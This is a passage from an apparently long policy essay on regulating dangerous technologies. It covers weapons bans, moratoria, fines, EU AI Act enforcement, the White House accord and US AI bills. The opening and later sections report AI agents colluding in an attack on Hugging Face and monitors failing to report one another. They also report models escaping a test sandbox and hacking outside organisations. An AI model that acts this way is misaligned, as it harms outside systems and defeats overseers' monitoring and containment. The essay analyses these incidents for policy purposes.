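A monitor could also notice bad behaviour and not report it. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator should not assume that one model will always report another.

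The test that led to the attack would not have met a single-failure criterion. With the usual safeguards turned off, one flaw in the software around the sandbox was enough to let the agents out. A rule modelled on the nuclear one would require that no single flaw or mistake could connect such a test to the outside world. The developer could meet it by running the test on computers with no physical connection to the internet and having a second team check for connections before the test began.

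For models already in use, the regulator could have testers switch off each layer in turn, on an isolated copy, and check whether the others still stop dangerous requests. The tests would also show whether staff had come to rely on one layer and neglected the rest. The developer could include the results in its safety case.

Theft of a model's weights could defeat several layers at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Classifiers, customer checks and monitoring normally run on the company's own computers, so a stolen copy, like a published one, would keep only the safeguards built into the model. Protection against theft must therefore also be redundant. A regulator could require, for instance, that two employees approve any copying of the weights and that separate equipment limit how much data can leave the building.

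## Banning destructive uses

Redundant safeguards protect against accidents and theft, but a developer that wants to cause harm can leave them out. Governments therefore ban some activities. A ban may cover a harmful use, a product, a capability (something a product must not be able to do), a line of research or a whole technology.

| What the law forbids | Example | What an inspector would have to observe |
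|---|---|---|
| A use | Spreading a disease as a weapon | The attack, or plans for one |
| A product | A bomb that sprays anthrax spores | The bomb, or a factory making its parts |
| A capability | An AI model that can break into well-defended computers | The results of tests on the model |
| A line of research | Experiments to make bird flu spread between mammals | Notes, samples and animals in every laboratory able to do the work |
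| A whole technology | All nanotechnology | Work in any laboratory that builds very small things, including those of chip makers |

Inspectors can recognise a bomb or a test result fairly easily. A ban on a use is harder to check because they may have nothing to find until somebody plans an attack. If a whole technology is banned, they have far too much to examine, most of it harmless.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Several entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also forbid making and keeping such weapons. This broader ban is harder to put into law because most of the materials and equipment are dual-use. For example, a fermenter, a tank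 for growing microbes, can produce a vaccine or anthrax.

### The general-purpose criterion

Both treaties handle dual use with the general-purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by its intended purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, countries may not make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease.) Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject tiny doses of it to treat muscle spasms. Iraq made about 19,000 litres of concentrated toxin before the 1991 Gulf War, far more than medical use could justify.

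The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates every poisonous chemical according to its intended use. It allows a waterworks to store chlorine for purifying drinking water but bans the use of chlorine as a weapon.

This wording covers weapons that nobody had thought of when diplomats drafted the treaties. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018 was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but using it still breached the convention. Lists are also useful, because an inspector can check a chemical against them without judging intent. The convention therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose but uses lists to decide which factories must declare their work and accept inspections.

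Defensive work is hard to separate from the uses a ban would cover, because scientists need some of an agent to test a gas mask or vaccine against it. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the project defensive because they wanted to know how such a bomb would perform. Another country that found out could reasonably have suspected a weapons programme.

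The criterion also doesn't cover carelessness. The Australian scientists who accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus had a peaceful purpose, so they broke no ban. Only rules on hazard studies, permission and containment apply to research like theirs.

### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three countries that kept its official documents. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and drugs openly and developed weapons in secret. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Hughes reports that the programme explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola.

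In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak, but the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. A country could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Western scientists believed the Soviet explanation for years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

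Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had by then been in force for 14 years.

The ban also failed to convince the people breaking it that the other side was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old weapons sites in December 1991. If inspectors had been able to visit both countries in the 1970s, they would have removed one of the Soviet programme's justifications, though perhaps not its main one.

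It is less clear that inspectors would have proved a breach. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts denied everything. But the visitors saw chambers for testing explosions and sprays of germs, which a vaccine maker hardly needs. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. A ban based on purpose is therefore enforceable against a large programme if somebody can get through the door, because the equipment and quantities give the purpose away. (Hughes writes that the United States withdrew from the convention in 2001. In fact it stayed in, but rejected a draft agreement on inspections.)

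### The argument for banning only uses

Many people would rather punish destructive uses than restrict a technology. Their argument rests on three claims:

- the technology has large benefits;
- the law can separate harmful uses from good ones;
- the authorities can deter or catch those who would break the rule.

Kitchen knives meet all three conditions well enough, so governments let adults buy them and prosecute stabbings.

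In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might not recognise them, so an escape could kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create such bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs, but chemists can produce those without a living mirror cell, so people would lose very little from a ban on mirror bacteria.

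Most dual-use technologies have large benefits, so the argument usually depends on the other two claims. The third is especially demanding, because a single successful attack could be a catastrophe. Suppose the threat of punishment and policing together have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each would-be attacker. With five attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. With 100, it is about 63 per cent. A ban on a use therefore works best when few people are able to break it. If the technology becomes cheaper, more people can attempt an attack, which weakens the ban even if the police are just as effective.

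### A synthesised pathogen

In 2017 Canadian scientists led by David Evans reported assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post. The work cost about $100,000. They wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine, but critics pointed out that somebody could recreate smallpox in much the same way. An inspector could tell the two viruses apart by reading their DNA, but would have more trouble telling a scientist who made smallpox to test a drug from one who made it to start an epidemic, since their orders and equipment might be identical.

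The quantity of a pathogen might not show whether it is meant for a weapon. Anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another, so an army that wants to attack a city with it needs a large stock. A contagious virus multiplies in its victims, so a single vial could start a pandemic. The general-purpose criterion is therefore much easier to apply to the Soviet anthrax factory than to a freezer that holds a vial of virus.

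Deterrence works better on governments than on individuals. A government has a territory and an army to lose, and a contagious virus could spread back and kill its own citizens. But fear of prison evidently did not stop the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult expected an apocalypse and had earlier tried to spread anthrax.

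Catching an attacker can also take years. In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a lawful reason to handle anthrax, and no inspector would have objected to his having it.

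The ban on using pathogens as weapons is necessary, but so are measures that reduce the number of people who can make these pathogens, such as screening DNA orders.

### A downloadable AI model

Most countries already forbid breaking into other people's computers, with or without AI. But defenders and attackers both begin by searching for flaws in software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ask who its customers are and whether they own the systems they want to test, but nobody can make these checks when anyone can download the model. The police may trace an attack afterwards, but the attacker is often in a country that will not extradite him.

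A developer can instead limit what the model can do before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and practice tasks. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking.

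On Moonshot's own test, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software, K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the precautions and 33 per cent for the older model, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The precautions therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model, so a hacker who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better tool than he had before.

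Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the frankness of Moonshot's announcement but noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Once the weights are public, it is too late to act on a bad result. Moonshot restricted the capability voluntarily. To make such a restriction mandatory, a regulator would have to set a maximum score and test the model before the company published the weights.

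Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is a promising method, because a user cannot easily restore knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models without text about biological threats, and the models still knew little about the subject after testers retrained them for 10,000 steps. But the models could use such information when someone put it in the prompt. Hacking skills may be harder to remove than knowledge of biological threats, because a model that is good at programming already has most of them.

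A model that is worse at finding software flaws is also less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software. In October, China proposed a narrower rule that would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malicious software, and restrict exports of tools that find flaws automatically. It seems right to treat the most clearly destructive products more strictly than dual-use ones, but an export ban does not address misuse at home.

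### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026. These apps are not a catastrophic technology, but the law is a good example of how to write a ban for a dual-use technology, since the same image generators also have many harmless uses.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the text of an AI Act ban that covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and material showing child sexual abuse. For a person or company that uses an AI system, this is a ban on a use, because they break the rule only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

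A company that supplies a system can break the rule in two ways. The first is to offer the system for that purpose, in which case the law bans the product. The second is to offer a general system without adequate safeguards when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. In that case the law restricts a capability, which the company may keep if it can reliably prevent the misuse.

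The condition about foreseeable results makes an inspector's job much easier because she does not have to prove what the company intended. She can upload a photograph of a consenting volunteer, ask for a nude and see whether the system refuses. Lawmakers could adopt a similar condition for AI models that might help to make pathogens, with testers asking for dangerous instructions. The exception for significant modification would leave a gap, though, because people who download a model can modify it.

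The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe €140 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. That is a weak deterrent to a small company whose whole business is the forbidden product, though it may be fair for a start-up that makes a mistake.

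The ban had little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That was only one day into the ban, and the authorities may yet close them. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban and notes that companies may still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. Exported nudification systems mostly harm people abroad, but an exported model that helped someone make a virus would endanger Europeans as well.

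### Three options for nanotechnology

If bans on uses leave gaps, a government might consider a broader ban. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2003), Glenn Harlan Reynolds compares prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation with plenty of civilian research.

He finds several problems with prohibition. A ban on assemblers, the tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, would leave most of the research leading up to them legal, so only the last steps would be done in secret. A broader ban would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Banned work would also be hard to detect, because the microscopes that researchers use are cheap and often homemade, and inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to look for. Officials would have to approve any work close to what was banned, which would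 slow down honest scientists without stopping dishonest ones.

His last objection is that a prohibition must be perfect. If it stopped 99.999 per cent of research but missed a few projects run by hostile states, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would have no defence. Hughes likewise argued that defence requires research.

The demand that a ban be perfect is too strong where the danger is an accident. If each of 100 projects has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. A ban that stops 99 of them reduces it to 1 per cent. Reynolds's objection is much stronger where the danger is deliberate attack, because the few who ignore the ban are also likely to be the most dangerous. Neither he nor Hughes shows that narrower bans fail, and a country can give up biological weapons while still studying germs for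 defence.

Under the military option, the government would classify much of the research as secret. Reynolds illustrates this with American atomic law. One small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that the invention contained a secret idea for producing bomb material. The law then barred the company's executives from their own invention until officials had investigated and cleared them. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme asked the authorities for a safe to store calculations he had made in his own laboratory. Making them had been illegal because he had no security clearance.

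Reynolds expects secret research to be less safe because fewer people can find its mistakes. He also doubts that the military should control cures for cancer or old age. The Soviet programme supports his view on safety, since secrecy at Sverdlovsk hid the cause of the deaths from residents.

He prefers modest regulation, like that of early genetic engineering. The state would require researchers to contain self-replicating machines and to design them so that they could not reproduce outside the laboratory. Because he thinks abuse is a greater danger than accidents, he would also consider licences for those who work with the riskiest kinds, export controls and professional ethics. He points out that the feared epidemics from genetic engineering never came and that a large industry developed.

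That record is encouraging, but the hazard turned out to be mild, so light rules would have looked just as successful if they had done nothing. Reynolds himself thought in 2003 that the ability to synthesise viruses might be a more immediate danger than nanotechnology and would require a second look at the rules. He was less accurate in expecting nanotechnology to reach the market faster than biotechnology had. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, so a broad ban in 2003 would have burdened chip makers for two decades without preventing any harm from one.

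### The case for a moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary ban. The campaign group ETC called for one on all nanotechnology research until scientists had investigated its safety, a less drastic proposal than Joy's permanent relinquishment. Supporters can argue that a moratorium only postpones the benefits and gives society time to study a hazard before more people learn to create it. A complete halt is also easier to enforce than a ban on bad purposes, because inspectors don't have to establish why someone was doing the research.

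The best precedent is from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine DNA from a tumour virus with E. coli bacteria, but he put off the experiment because colleagues feared it might create an infectious cancer. In 1974 he and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments, including those that might create deadly bacteria or viruses. Scientists generally complied until a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975 drew up safety guidelines, which the US government turned into rules for the research it funded. Many companies followed these rules even though they did not have to.

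This shows that a moratorium can work, but the scientists knew each other, most of them depended on public grants, the letter named particular experiments, and the halt lasted only months. ETC's proposal lacked these advantages, since it covered a whole field and nobody could say when the field's safety questions would be settled. Reynolds accepts that a moratorium on specific parts of nanotechnology might be justified one day.

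People have had the same debate about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on a capability, superintelligence, until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

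Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before it exists, so inspectors would probably have to monitor very large training runs instead. These need data centres that are hard to hide, which gives a moratorium on AI training one advantage over one on virology. The advantage may shrink as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so the permitted size of a run would have to fall over time. Rival companies also have little reason to stop unless they can see that the others have stopped.

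### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that these companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. According to him, the Trump administration then asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

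If the reports are right, the request was for a voluntary moratorium on a line of research, not a ban on a destructive use, because the companies were looking for weaknesses so they could warn people about them.

The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, does not mention a pause. It says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies are limiting the spread of knowledge by restricting access to the findings and not publishing their methods. They are also restricting a capability by strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

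Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. She argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

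Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view because a third could do the same. This is weaker evidence about a foreign laboratory with less capable models. Such a laboratory may get results faster by stealing them, and it cannot steal research that nobody has done. A short pause could therefore make sense while banks and governments switch to the new standards. The pause would also have a natural end, as the 1974 moratorium did. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

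Limits on publication are easier to defend than a pause, and they appeal even to some opponents of research bans. Hughes recalls that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and firm defender of new technologies, joined Joy in 2005 to condemn the online publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. There is reason to keep methods of breaking encryption secret even after everyone has switched to new standards, because spies can store encrypted messages today and the new standards will not protect those copies.

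## How mandates are enforced, and the limits set by law

A regulator can order a developer to study a hazard or refrain from a dangerous use, but the developer may treat the order as optional if it loses nothing by disobeying. Regulators and courts can penalize disobedience in several ways, which the table lists roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
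| Information demand | The developer must answer questions or hand over documents | In 2014 US officials fined General Motors $7,000 a day for late answers about its ignition switch |
| Corrective order | The developer must fix a fault by a set date | British safety inspectors serve "improvement notices" on employers |
| Fine | The developer pays | GM paid $35 million for reporting the faulty switch late |
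| Suspension | Work stops until the regulator is satisfied | In 2007 Texas A&M University had to halt its research on dangerous pathogens |
| Licence withdrawal | The developer loses the right to do the work | In 2016 US regulators decided to revoke the certificate of a Theranos laboratory that ran unreliable blood tests |
| Injunction | A judge forbids or requires an act, and can jail people who disobey | In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work |
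| Criminal charge | Prosecutors take the company or its staff to court | Juries convicted two men of misleading officials about the Davis-Besse reactor |

The order is only rough, because a suspension can cost far more than a fine. After the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor was discovered, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a fine of $5.45 million, and the owner paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. But the NRC also kept the plant shut for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost the owner about $600 million.

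### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher sanctions only if a company does not cooperate. If the company then fixes the problem, the regulator should relax again. They drew this approach as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because it should settle most cases, warnings and fines above it, and loss of the licence at the narrow top.

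A company may break a rule because it misunderstood it, lacks competent staff, or has calculated that breaking it is profitable. If officials punish every violation, well-meaning companies learn to hide their problems and call their lawyers, but if officials only persuade, the calculating companies will take advantage. Starting with persuasion and moving to punishment if a company still doesn't comply lets the regulator treat companies differently without knowing their motives in advance.

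Mild enforcement measures work partly because harsher ones exist. A manager listens more carefully to an inspector who could eventually close the plant. Intermediate measures matter too, because a regulator that can only send letters or withdraw a licence will hesitate to withdraw it over a moderate breach, and the company will know that.

This approach suits cases where a regulator and a company will deal with each other for years and breaches do limited harm. It fits catastrophic technologies less well, because a laboratory that ignores a warning about its air filters might start a pandemic before it receives a second one. Braithwaite later wrote that officials should normally begin with dialogue even at an unsafe nuclear plant, though compelling reasons could override this. For such technologies, a regulator would do better to choose its first step according to the worst harm that the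 next breach could do. It might respond to a late report with a phone call, but it should make a laboratory that is venting unfiltered air stop work the same day.

### What a fine can deter

Economists have a simple test for whether a penalty deters, which goes back to work by Gary Becker in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

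If the law caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, a developer with a turnover of $60 billion a year can be fined at most $1.8 billion. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $450 million, which deters only breaches that gain the company less than that.

Suppose the developer's next model will earn $10 billion a year in profit until a rival overtakes it, and skipping a safety test would put the model on sale earlier. A two-week head start is worth about $385 million, and the fine is enough to deter the developer from skipping the test. But a three-week head start is worth about $577 million, so a company that cared only about profit would skip it.

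The next table applies the same calculation to three real caps, for the same developer.

| Cap on the fine | Largest fine | Gain deterred at 25% detection | Gain deterred at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: $1 million per violation | $1 million | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: 3% of turnover | $1.8 billion | $450 million | $900 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practices: 7% of turnover | $4.2 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.1 billion |

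California's maximum penalty equals about nine minutes of this developer's sales. The European caps are much higher, but oddly, the developer risks a larger fine for supplying a nudification app than for failing to assess whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen.

Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, and a regulator can often improve detection without a new law, by hiring inspectors or protecting whistleblowers. Outsiders can also detect violations. A small watchdog group used a public-records request to discover that Texas A&M had not reported a researcher's laboratory infection with brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

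A legislature could also tie the fine to the developer's gain from breaking the rule. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the fine must be more than four times the gain to deter a violation. American criminal law allows fines of up to twice the gain or the loss, but a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent.

Fines have an advantage over liability when a developer could not pay for the harm it might cause. Damages have to match that harm, but a fine only has to exceed the gain from the breach divided by the chance of detection. In the example, a fine of $1.8 billion, which the developer can afford, deters a breach worth $400 million even if the breach could do a trillion dollars of damage. However, the regulator must impose the fine for breaking the rule, without waiting for an accident.

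This calculation still overstates how well fines deter. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and appeals can delay payment for years. A start-up that hopes to be worth billions may gain more from a breach than it could ever pay in fines. But managers also worry about their reputations and their consciences, so some companies obey rules they would profit from breaking.

### The EU's enforcement since August 2026

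The European Commission has had escalating powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists them. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and order corrective measures or have a model taken off the market under Article 93. Article 101 allows fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) confirms that these are capped at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

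Parts of the Act resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. For example, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding a corrective measure. If the developer offers to reduce a risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding.

In practice the Commission has started with the mildest measures. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, the Commission began with talks, as Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra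 questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating the hacks (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether the developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

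By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that it might do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

A formal case would be harder to bring because the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt the Act extends that far. The Commission may therefore be right to collect evidence slowly, since a court could overturn a hasty fine and leave testing entirely outside the law.

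The AI Office also depends on learning about incidents in time. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but five months after the attack it was still reading replies. That may be fast enough for deciding on a fine, but it would be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

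### Stop orders

A fine lets the developer decide whether to proceed. A company that thinks the regulator's fears are unfounded, or that the potential gain is worth the fine, can pay it and continue. If the harm would be irreversible, the regulator needs to be able to stop the work.

Under British workplace safety law, an improvement notice gives an employer time to fix a fault, and an appeal suspends the notice. An inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can instead serve a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity at once. This notice normally stays in force during an appeal, so the employer bears the cost of the delay if the inspector was wrong.

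That cost can be worth paying even when the danger is unlikely. In the earlier worked example, halting the technology for 14 days by mistake would lose about $380 million of its benefits. A 14-day halt is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the $100 trillion disaster is more than about 1 in 260,000.

American courts have long accepted emergency action of this kind. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy, without a prior hearing, poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A stop order on an AI model does less lasting damage than destroying food, since the company still has the model when the order ends.

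An order to stop has to come before an irreversible step, such as the publication of a model's weights. Whoever issues it also has to decide what stopping involves, because a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and a hospital may rely on the AI model that an official wants to turn off.

Officials could abuse this power, or use it in a panic. The law should therefore make an emergency order expire after a few weeks unless the regulator publishes its reasons and a court agrees to extend it.

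### The White House accord

The United States has so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding", calls for four layers of controls and auditing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

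The accord set no dates. Stan (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment | What each company must do, and when |
|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
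| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish and has no penalties, so a company that misses any of its other deadlines breaks no law. Officials might be able to use consumer-protection law against a company that advertised an audit that never took place, but probably not against one that hired a careless auditor. Apart from embarrassment, the penalty F in the deterrence formula is close to zero.

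Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Supporters can also point out that the companies agreed on firm dates within ten weeks, while an American agency may need a year to write a rule. A joint promise may also help when each company fears that spending on safety will put it behind the others. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out stricter rules.

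On 16 September, before the accord was signed, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Under the accord, each company sets its own standards and chooses its own auditor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" when he signed it.

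On the day the accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal safety team is a weak safeguard unless someone outside the company hears its warnings and can act on them. Under the accord, an auditor might hear the warnings but has no power to act. The accord could still be useful if the audits are thorough and the companies publish the results, but it provides no way to deal with a company that stops cooperating or never signed.

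### Two designs for an American law

Congress has not agreed on a replacement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. But the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

A draft US Senate bill would give developers of the most advanced AI models a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text or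 settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

A duty of care by itself usually matters after an accident, when a court asks whether the company was careless. If officials could also demand proof that the company was meeting its duty, they could find a breach before anyone was hurt.

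Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

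The most important difference between the senators' draft and Anthropic's is who has to go to court. The senators' draft would let the government block a model first, and the company would have to sue to release it. Anthropic's would require the government to sue before blocking a model, and the company could presumably release it in the meantime unless the judge issued a temporary order. If the company published the weights during that time, the government could not undo the release by winning its case a month later.

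"Imminent" is also a very demanding standard. In the example of the $100 trillion disaster, refusal was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1 in 1,000. If a judge took "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean that a catastrophe is more likely than not, she would have to allow a system with a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous and an expected loss of $40 trillion. A judge might read the words more loosely, but a company's lawyers would argue for the strict reading.

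Anthropic's approach would protect developers from sudden orders issued without a published standard, like the one that removed two of Anthropic's models in June. A judge is also less likely than a political appointee to punish a company that the president dislikes. But Congress could provide most of this protection by letting officials block a model for a short time and then requiring them to justify the order in court, under a standard that accounts for both the size of the harm and its probability.

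The senators' talks had reached a standstill by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the November election and the new Congress in January. By early December Congress had passed neither bill. Both bills, and Senator Warner's separate bill to create an AI Safety Board, will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before the new Congress meets.

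### Prior restraint on speech

Even a bill that passed could fail in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law would treat requiring regulatory approval for AI models and classifying AI research as secret. Mark and Scher think both are possible, but that classifying research faces the harder constitutional test.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, makes it difficult for a regulator to block publication. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops somebody from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

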